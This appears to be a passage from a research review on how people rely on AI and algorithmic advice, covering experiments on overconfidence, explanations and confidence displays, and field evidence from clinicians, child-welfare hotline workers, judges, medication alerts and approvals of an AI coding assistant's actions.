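Knowing a system's accuracy doesn't help people who overestimate their own. Suppose Ruth believes she judges 85% of bags correctly, when the true figure is 75%. The airport tells her that an aid is 80% accurate, and she believes it. Because she thinks she is more accurate than the aid, she will sensibly keep her own answer whenever they disagree. She will be right on 75 bags in 100, when she could have been right on 80 by following the aid.

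He, Buijsman and Gadiraju think something like this happened in their experiments, in which people predicted the outcomes of loan applications with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. They first considered a different explanation, that people under-rely on accurate systems because they don't grasp what a percentage means in practice, so they explained the stated accuracy with analogies to familiar things. The 281 participants in the first experiment saw either no accuracy figure, the figure alone, or the figure with an analogy. In the second experiment, each of 248 participants saw analogies from several fields, so that a dislike of one field wouldn't affect the result.

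Analogies did not produce appropriate reliance in either experiment, even among people who were poor with numbers. When people found an analogy helpful, it had a limited effect on their trust ratings but did not improve their reliance or performance. This is fairly good evidence that poor understanding is not the main problem. It is weaker evidence that overconfidence is, an explanation the researchers inferred afterwards and recommended for further study. An accuracy of 75% is also an easy test of overconfidence, because even modest overconfidence would lead a person to prefer their own answer.

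The study of logic puzzles tested the idea more directly. Participants who overestimated how well they had done tended to rely on the AI too little. He and colleagues connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. The link could have other causes, since researchers can't assign people to be overconfident. For example, someone who misreads a puzzle may be both sure of a wrong answer and unable to see why the AI's answer is better.

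The researchers then tried to correct people's self-assessments with a tutorial that gave the right answers and explained participants' mistakes. Self-assessment improved greatly, but the overall improvement in appropriate reliance and performance was not statistically significant. People who had overestimated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves made significantly worse use of it, even though they now judged their own performance more accurately. The researchers suspect that learning they were better than they had thought led these people to consider themselves superior to the AI. The tutorial was also meant to show that AI advice can be wrong, so it may have lowered their opinion of the AI as well.

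People evidently need to know both an algorithm's accuracy and their own to decide when to rely on it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants an algorithm's accuracy and gave them training and summary feedback from which they could judge their own skill. They conclude from three experiments that this direct comparison encouraged people to use the algorithm selectively. Feedback doesn't always have that effect. According to the paper on loans, Green and others gave people feedback on individual decisions in two risk-assessment tasks and found that people could not judge their own accuracy and did not adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

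### What people know about their own reliance

People are generally more likely to accept advice from a system they judge to be more reliable, as Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), among others, found. But a high estimate of accuracy and a high match rate may both come from agreement, since someone who already agrees with a recommendation will accept it and, without feedback, count it as correct. Changing someone's estimate therefore may not change their behaviour. Reported trust is also a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju cite Buçinca and others, who found that subjective measures did not predict how well people performed on real decision tasks.

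Asking people how accurate a system is can also lead them to learn its accuracy. A student who must estimate an aid's accuracy after each of 160 ships has a reason to keep track of its mistakes, and an ordinary user does not. Asking only once, at the end, avoids this problem, but people may form an estimate only when asked. Cheung and colleagues add that self-reports require people to recognise their own trust, which they may not do accurately.

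*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment with 342 Chinese undergraduates, suggests that people are often wrong about their own reliance as well. The students answered reasoning questions, and two-thirds of them then consulted ChatGPT for up to three turns per question before giving a final answer. The study compared how much these students thought they had relied on ChatGPT with their actual reliance, measured from their answers and chat logs. Students with ordinary access accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations and scored 0.41 on an index of how well perceived reliance matched actual reliance. Students who also received a brief prompt to reflect before their final answer accepted 39.7% and scored 0.59.

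The prompt may have made students more aware of their reliance, or it may have reduced their reliance to a level closer to what they already believed it to be. The paper does not treat awareness as the cause of the better decisions, because the two measures are not independent. Students without the prompt were also more likely to credit themselves when they were right and blame outside causes when they were wrong (0.42 on another index, against 0.21 with the prompt). A user who remembers the system's good advice as their own idea will underestimate both the system's accuracy and how often they followed its advice.

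## Whether users tell right advice from wrong advice

Someone who knows exactly how accurate a system is still has to decide which of its recommendations to reject. Ruth might know that an aid labels 80 of 100 bags correctly without knowing which 20 labels are wrong.

### Ten datasets

The broadest evidence comes from Berger and colleagues, whose ten datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks include diagnosing skin lesions, judging whether news headlines are true and predicting whether offenders will be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. When the answers differed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

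People accepted correct advice only 14 percentage points more often than wrong advice. In signal-detection terms, their sensitivity was low (d′ of about 0.43), and their bias of about 0.63 shows a marked tendency to reject advice, whether right or wrong.

Even this small difference doesn't prove that people evaluated the advice. People are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so anyone who switches more readily when unsure will accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose Ruth uses the 80% aid, and is 95% sure on half the bags and 55% sure on the rest. If she never switches when she is sure, and switches in a random 40% of disagreements when she isn't, she will accept the aid's label in 36% of disagreements when it is right and 15% when it is wrong. The difference is 21 points, although she never considers whether a particular label is plausible.

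In six of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who changed their answer. In the other four, they inferred acceptance by comparing separate groups. If 40% of the group without advice disagreed with the AI on a case and only 30% of the advised group did, disagreement was 10 percentage points lower out of a possible 40, for an acceptance rate of 25%.

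Both methods probably overstate acceptance. The inferred rates do so because they can't fall below zero. Similarly, the method based on repeated judgements counts any change towards the AI's answer as acceptance and ignores changes away from it. Endoscopists in two datasets judged the same video clips at least two weeks apart, and some would have changed their answers without any advice.

The paper's accuracy figures support this suspicion. At acceptance rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, people's accuracy should have risen by about 9 points where the AI was right and fallen by about 11 points where it was wrong. The actual changes were between 5 and 6 points in each direction, which would correspond to acceptance rates of roughly 20% and 9%.

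The cases counted as rejecting wrong advice include some where the AI gave hardly any advice, so users needed no skill to keep their own answer. In the headline dataset, ChatGPT answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines and mislabelled another 20%. Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in scoring "unsure" as wrong, so about two-thirds of the model's "wrong" answers in that dataset were "unsure" answers.

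### Combining separate judgements

Berger and colleagues compare AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person, also working without advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing people's unaided answers. It produced more correct decisions than advice did in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and about 4.5 points overall.

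Combining the paper's averages gives a rough idea of how often each arrangement led to the right answer.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 69% |
| One person with AI advice | 72–74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| Person and AI, with a second person to break ties | 77% |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. People were slightly better than the AI at classifying book reviews (88% against 84%) but far worse at spotting fake hotel reviews (51% against 87%). Still, the overall order is typical. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

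Berger and colleagues give two reasons why advice did worse than the tie-breaking procedure: people can't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough, and they accept too little of it. Their figures suggest that the second reason explains nearly all of the difference. Tie-breakers were hardly better at distinguishing right from wrong than people who received advice (d′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43). They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. But they sided with it more than twice as often as people who received advice, which helped because the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements.

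On average, following the AI would have worked about as well as adding a second person. But the tie-breaking procedure ensures that at least one person has independently reached every final decision, which matters where the law or professional ethics requires human judgement. The procedure uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so a fairer test would compare it with two people who both receive advice.

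The procedure also depends on the tie-breaker having some skill at the task. In 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with explanations or other extra information, the procedure did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results were all on hotel reviews, where tie-breakers were only slightly more accurate than chance.

### When the parts of a system agree

A system that combines several kinds of data, such as photographs and text, could help users tell whether the system's advice is right by showing what each kind suggests on its own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this in an experiment where 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced.

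OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car from its photographs and specifications. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. The researchers selected listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was right.

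| Separate verdicts | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 points | 62.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points | 66.3% |
| Disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 points | 63.2% |
| Disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 points | 63.7% |

Participants who could see that the verdicts agreed followed more of the correct advice, but they caught only 25% of the errors, compared with 37.5% when the agreement was hidden. Their decisions still improved by about 4 points because most of the advice was right. If people reacted the same way to other systems, showing agreement would improve decisions when the system was right in more than about 58% of the cases where the verdicts agreed, and make them worse below that.

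Visible disagreement had almost no effect, but in an experiment by Lu and others, which the paper cites, a second AI opinion that contradicted the first made people rely less on the first, whether the first was right or wrong. Neither kind of display helped people tell which advice to reject.

Participants understandably treated agreement as reassuring, since it would be in many systems and they received no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. The paper points out that both verdicts came from the same model, which might make the same mistake twice, but a car buyer may not think of that. The result needs replication with other cars, because only eight of the listings with agreeing verdicts had wrong advice.

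With every version of the display, participants would have done better by following all the advice. They got 62% to 67% of decisions right, while the AI got 75% right. They rejected 30.5% of its recommendations, and 68% of the rejected recommendations were correct. If they had rejected advice at random, about 75% would have been correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

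Nobody judged the cars without an AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of this slight advantage came from evaluating the advice. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed 68% of correct advice and 56% of wrong advice. They would have produced the same figures by giving the AI's answer on a random quarter of listings and judging the rest themselves with 58% accuracy. Participants who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations followed 77% of correct advice and 65% of wrong advice. Those figures would result from giving the AI's answer on a random 42% of listings and judging the rest with 61% accuracy. The fuller display may have led people to defer more without making them much better at choosing when to defer.

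### Trust from one case to the next

People's trust in a system changes as they see it succeed and fail. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) examined whether people's current trust predicts how they treat the next recommendation. Participants worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

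Twenty of the participants were doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Without help, doctors were right 74% of the time on this task, and the AI was right 71%. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and differed from their own, these doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When the AI's diagnosis was right and differed from their own, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Sixty other people, who answered science questions, showed the same pattern.

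Srinivasan and Thomason interpret very high or low trust as a bias that clouds people's judgement, but the figures can be explained without such a bias. Someone who becomes more willing to switch to the AI's answer will accept more wrong advice and reject less correct advice, even if their ability to tell the two apart stays the same. Whether high trust does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user.

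Trust may also not be what causes people to switch. The analysis pools everyone's decisions at each level of trust, so it mixes changes in one person's trust with lasting differences between people. People who are bad at a task have good reason both to trust the AI more and to switch more often. Pooling also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individuals. The correlations between trust and switching range from 0.80 to 0.95, but they are calculated from the average switch rate at each trust level, which hides most of the variation in single decisions.

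### Whether people miss more errors from a better system

People have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right, so they might catch a smaller share of its errors. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). The 193 participants chose one of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and adjust for hazards such as thunderstorms.

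Gegoff and colleagues gave participants an aid that recommended one vehicle. The aid was 90% reliable for half the participants and 65% reliable for the other half. The researchers told participants roughly how reliable it was and gave them feedback after every mission. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate.

Participants with the better aid had a higher hit rate (93% against 88%), trusted the aid more and decided about three seconds faster. Gegoff and colleagues also expected them to miss more of the aid's errors, as earlier studies had found. In one study they describe, people supervising a simulated swarm of vehicles accepted more wrong advice when the system was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. But the researchers found no significant overall difference in how often their own participants rejected wrong advice (p = 0.11).

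That is weak evidence that there was no difference. The better aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, so each participant had at most 12 wrong recommendations to catch. With the more detailed of two displays, participants rejected 65% of the better aid's wrong recommendations and 76% of the weaker aid's, a significant difference in a planned comparison. There was no such difference with the less detailed display, but the two displays did not differ significantly in the size of this effect. The results are compatible with users having a moderate tendency to miss a larger share of a better system's errors.

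People can miss a larger share of a better aid's errors but fewer errors overall, because it makes fewer. If every lapse in reliability led to a wrong recommendation, people who caught 65% of the better aid's errors would miss 3.5 per 100 missions, while those who caught 76% of the weaker aid's would miss 8.4. A supervisor who looked only at the share of errors caught would wrongly conclude that the better aid had made people worse at their jobs. Checking a good aid less closely may also be sensible when checking takes time.

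The hit rates need similar caution. A hit required participants to accept the right vehicle and also judge the aid's information correctly, so someone who followed a correct recommendation but overlooked a small error in the calculations didn't score a hit. The lower hit rate with the weaker aid therefore may not show that people rejected its correct advice more often, although Gegoff and colleagues interpret it that way. The difference in hit rates persisted when the researchers analysed only the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so the mix of missions doesn't explain it.

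### When reasons help

Designers often try to help users spot errors by showing how a system reached its answer. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the less detailed display showed a final score for each vehicle. The more detailed one also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much each changed the score, so a participant could compare these with the map and see that the aid had missed a thunderstorm.

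This information raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%, reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5, and removed the gap in hit rates between the two aids. But it had no detectable overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, even though it made the aid's mistakes easier to find. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the better aid didn't examine the extra information closely, but they didn't record where anyone looked.

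Other research on the same task had similar results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that more detail about an aid's reasoning helped people use it more accurately. In earlier experiments they describe, more detail helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, but mainly because they accepted more of the correct advice. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which extra detail made people worse at telling the two apart.

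The explanations in the used-car experiment were harder to check. They were one or two sentences about the car's condition or specifications, and a participant who didn't know what such a car was worth could hardly use them to judge the advice. Participants who saw explanations followed correct advice more often than those who didn't (74.6% against 69.9%) and caught errors about as often (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference well within chance). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research by Kim and others, which found that people relied less on wrong answers in particular when the explanation contradicted itself. People can detect such contradictions without knowing the subject.

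Srinivasan and Thomason had more success by adapting the AI's explanations to the user's trust. When trust was below 5 out of 10, users saw reasons for the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, they saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Meta's language model Llama 3.1, and half of them received these explanations.

| When trust was very low or very high | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
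|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| The two error rates added, both trust levels | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum of the two error rates measures how well people tell right advice from wrong in individual cases. It equals 100% minus the difference between how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. That difference therefore rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. Unlike the agreement display in the used-car study, these explanations appear to have made people better at choosing which advice to accept.

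One reason may be that participants saw an argument against the model's answer only when the model had been less certain. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and showed the most common answer. They took the opposing argument from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so there was none to show when all ten attempts agreed. Participants could already see how certain the model was from its stated confidence, but they may have given more weight to an argument than to a percentage.

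Some of the benefit of explanations in the earlier experiments with a simulated AI may have come from the delay, because participants who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. A ten-second pause without any explanation reduced the acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for ten seconds before its advice, didn't help when trust was low, but waiting after the advice might still help.

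Always showing supporting reasons was less useful than showing them only when trust was low, and it made the doctors' decisions worse. But matching explanations to trust is hard in practice because people have to report their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, and their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported.

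### When confidence helps

A system can also show its confidence in each answer. Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students an aid that was right 75% of the time, and about half of them also saw, on each mission, whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students rejected more of the aid's wrong advice when its confidence was lower, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Their overall results were no better than those of students who didn't see the aid's confidence.

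One would expect this if a low-confidence message makes people more sceptical without helping them find the error. Suppose an aid is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases. If people follow its advice in those cases 10 percentage points less often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy falls by 2 points. To keep their accuracy the same, they would have to reduce their acceptance of wrong advice by 1.5 times as much as their acceptance of correct advice.

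Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots seem to have had the same difficulty. The pilots used a system that advised them about ice building up in flight. Those who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to accept bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. By the threshold rule, this is a good strategy only if the pilot's own judgement is more accurate than the low-confidence advice. A confidence display therefore helps most when it separates cases where the system is better than the user from cases where it is worse. If the system is better even when its confidence is low, a user who knows nothing else should follow all of its advice.

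### Expertise

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about a task find it easier to recognise bad advice. Inkpen and others (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found that stronger users were better than weaker ones at telling right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice (p = 0.025). But Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without advice and found no systematic difference between the top and bottom thirds in how well they distinguished correct advice or how readily they accepted it.

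How well users appear to tell right advice from wrong advice depends partly on which decisions are counted. If all decisions are counted, users who are more accurate on their own will nearly always appear to discriminate better, because their own answers tend to agree with correct advice and conflict with wrong advice. Suppose two people, without evaluating the advice, give an AI's answer in a random quarter of cases and their own in the rest. If one is right 90% of the time unaided, that person will follow correct advice 60 percentage points more often than wrong advice. If the other is right 60% of the time, the difference will be only 15 points.

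Berger and colleagues avoid this by counting only cases where the user and the AI disagree, but that leaves little data on the best performers. In one of their skin-cancer datasets, each clinician judged 15 lesions. A clinician who got 13 right without help made only two mistakes that the AI could have corrected, far too few to show whether that person recognises good advice. Even averages over a third of the clinicians would be imprecise.

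Their finding that advice improved accuracy at every skill level is also less certain for the weakest group. They sorted people by a single set of unaided answers, so the bottom third included some who had been unlucky. Those people would probably have done better the next time even without advice, while some in the top third would have done worse. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much advice helped weak performers and understates how much it helped strong ones.

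## Evidence from professionals and systems in use

Most participants in the studies so far were students or online volunteers who lost little by being wrong. Professionals have training and experience, and their mistakes can harm people, so they may treat recommendations differently. They are harder to study because researchers rarely control the system's accuracy and often can't find out which decisions were right.

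### Clinicians with simulated advice

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalyse four studies of medical diagnosis. Radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and other clinicians read ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or judged endoscopy clips of the gut. The paper reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although its descriptions of the individual studies add up to 314 clinicians and about 14,000 decisions, most of them from the endoscopy study. The clinicians and cases were real, but the clinicians were answering online questionnaires, mostly with a simulated AI, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

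All four studies used the sequential design, so readers can estimate how often clinicians agreed with the AI before they saw its advice.

| Study | AI's accuracy | Match before advice | Match after advice | Changed to AI's answer | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate influence | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 80% | 75% | 81% | 7% | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| X-ray | 78% | 58% | 72% | 19% | 0.46 | −0.22 | 0.27 |
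| ECG | 70% | 69% | 79% | 10% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| MRI | 80% | 71% | 71% | 3% | 0.28 | −0.59 | 0.00 |

Endoscopists had already reached the AI's answer in about 75% of cases before seeing its advice, and their final decisions agreed with it 81% of the time. A hospital that recorded only the final decisions might wrongly conclude that they depended heavily on the AI. In the MRI study, the match rate was 71% both before and after the advice.

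The match rates don't rise with the AI's accuracy either. The least accurate AI had the second-highest match rate, and one of the two most accurate had the lowest. But the four studies involved different tasks and clinicians, so comparing them provides no evidence about whether any of the clinicians would notice a change in accuracy.

The influence index measures how much agreement with the AI rose after people saw its advice, adjusted for chance, whether or not the advice was right. The zero for MRI is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, where the index is positive for every subgroup of radiologists.

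When the clinician and the AI disagree at first, appropriate reliance has its usual case-level meaning. When they agree from the start, agreement on a right answer counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident, and agreement on a wrong answer only if the clinician becomes less confident. Appropriate influence adjusts this score for chance, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

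The low MRI result of −0.59 may mostly show that the radiologists' confidence did not change. They scored 0.28, where chance would have given about 0.55, but the chance figure assumes that confidence always changes, rising half the time and falling half the time. A radiologist who is rightly sure of a diagnosis and stays exactly as sure when the AI agrees gets no credit. This may have happened often, since the radiologist and the AI were both right from the start in roughly two-thirds of the MRI cases.

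It also isn't clear that the radiologists were wrong to keep their own answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer about six times in seven. But they were right on 79% of scans without help and the AI was right on 80%, so when the two disagreed, each was about equally likely to be right. Switching to the AI's answer every time would have raised the radiologists' accuracy by about one percentage point. Campagner and colleagues suggest telling the radiologists more about the technology's potential, but it would probably be more useful to show them in which kinds of disagreement the AI tends to be right.

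The paper also compares types of user. In the ECG study, when advice came without an explanation, novices changed to the AI's answer in 25% of decisions and experts in 6%. It is plausible that novices switch more often, but the paper's confidence intervals look far too narrow. In the X-ray study, seven people judged 12 images each, for a total of 84 decisions, yet the interval for the match rate among the more accurate half is only one percentage point either way. With so few decisions, it should be more than ten points either way.

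### A faulty score in child welfare

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test with real decisions. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse, that is, send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool scores each child involved on the risk of a further report and the risk of removal from home, and the report receives the highest of these scores. If the highest removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

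The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score that workers saw with the score that the tool should have shown. Most of the errors were small. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases.

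Workers did respond to the tool. After it was introduced, the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for reports that qualified for a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%. Workers screened in only 66% of the reports that the tool actually flagged, and most of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway, since they had screened in 58% of such reports without a score.

The main test compares reports with similar displayed scores. For example, two families might both have a displayed score of 13 when one should have had 17. A worker who simply follows the score will treat them alike. But among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the hotline workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. When a report should have had a mandatory flag, workers were about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever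 score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers also seem to have chosen sensibly. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among screened-in reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were underestimates led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

This is good evidence that workers didn't follow the score blindly, but much weaker evidence that they detected its errors. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they might have recognised a dangerous case without thinking the score was wrong, or even looking at it.

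The comparison also can't show how much a wrong score swayed workers, because the errors weren't random. In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) could partly predict the size of the error from the characteristics of the case. Among reports with the same correct score, those shown with too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in, after adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. The low scores are unlikely to have caused this increase. These reports were probably riskier than even the correct score indicated, and among those investigated, the odds that the family received services or had a closed case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. The low scores may still have discouraged some investigations, but the extra risk would hide that effect.

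There is less evidence on scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers screened in 57% of wrongly flagged reports, against 66% of all flagged ones, which suggests that they overrode wrong flags more often than correct ones. But the follow-up found only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the 57% figure could easily be off by 15 points either way. Fogliato and colleagues found signs that a wrong flag made workers more likely to screen a report in than no flag did (p = 0.02, above their significance threshold of 0.01). The two findings are compatible, because wrong flags may influence workers less often than correct ones but still influence some of them.

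Fogliato and colleagues decided against isolating a flag's effect by comparing reports that score just below and just above the cut-off, because the scores move in steps and reports on either side may differ in important ways.

The conditions favoured the workers in Allegheny County. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, and they could still see the correct records when the tool misread them. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones, a difference that a single match rate would average out.

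There may be no correct match rate in this setting. The score predicts certain future events, while workers must also consider the allegation, recent investigations and the county's resources, and may have other aims. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that automatically investigating the highest-scoring reports would have screened in 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the rest. Workers screened in 62% and 53%, respectively.

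### Judges who overrule a risk score

Judges in many American courts see a prediction of whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw recommendations from one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, followed them 70% of the time, but this figure includes decisions they would have made anyway. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of the same tool, which its authors believed to be the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges. When scores are provided in randomly chosen cases, the remaining cases show how often judges make the recommended decision without seeing a score.

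A harder problem is that nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of them, 8 of whom go on to offend. The judge jails the other 20 against the algorithm's recommendation. The court's records would be the same whether all 20 of those decisions were right or all were wrong.

Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes for jailed defendants if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 8 offend, and a more lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 12 offend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the ten additional releases account for the four extra offences. About 40% of the defendants on whom the two judges differ would offend if released. Researchers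 have to extrapolate for the ten whom even the lenient judge jails.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for measuring the quality of overrides when outcomes are missing in this way. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. According to *Man and machine*, one possible reason is that underperforming judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

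The studies of hotline workers and judges set different standards, which may partly explain why the workers seem to have done much better. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers did anything other than follow the score, whereas the judges had to predict better than an algorithm. The errors also differed. The Allegheny tool had misread records that workers could check for themselves. A judge has to spot the ordinary mistakes of a working algorithm and has no record to check for what a defendant will do in the future.

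### Pressure to agree

A judge can follow an algorithm's recommendation because it is persuasive or because it offers protection from blame if a released defendant commits a serious crime. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period when judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, so better information can't explain the change. Albright thinks the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability.

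The effect of pressure is clearer around elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. A court that tracked only how often decisions matched recommendations could have concluded that judges gained and then lost trust in the algorithm within months, although nothing in the study suggests that its accuracy had changed.

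Comparisons like these can isolate the effect of pressure to follow a recommendation because the pressure changes while the quality of the prediction doesn't. In Allegheny County the two changed together, because a very high score both indicated high risk and made it more trouble for the worker to disagree.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors dismiss many of these warnings. Whether they are right to do so depends heavily on which warnings researchers examine.

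*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about patients' kidney function over three years. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Reviewers examined the medical records behind 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, by contrast, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382, so at least 172 of those overrides (86%) were of alerts the reviewers did not consider relevant.

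Both studies can be right. For the second, researchers chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting many of those alerts to be irrelevant, so its 7.3% doesn't describe alerts in general. In the first, reviewers examined only overrides, so it can show how often prescribers were wrong to dismiss an alert but not how often they were wrong to follow one. To calculate the share of correct decisions, reviewers need a random sample of both overridden and accepted alerts, which they should preferably judge without knowing what the doctor decided.

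Comparisons between doctors have a similar problem. In the kidney study, 40 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 overrode 70%. The first group may have stopped reading the alerts because they received so many. But they may also have treated more patients with long-standing kidney disease, for whom they had already considered the warning. Frequent overriders' decisions were only slightly less likely to be appropriate than other doctors', which gives little support to the first explanation. Giving all the doctors the same test prescriptions would separate the effect of their habits from that of their patients' needs.

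### Approving an AI assistant's actions

Programmers now face a similar stream of requests from AI assistants. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of these requests and that manual review can become habitual. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue".

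The 97% approval rate is poor evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous command instead of none would lower a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. At least 29 of every 30 rejections would be of harmless commands, which the user may not have wanted.

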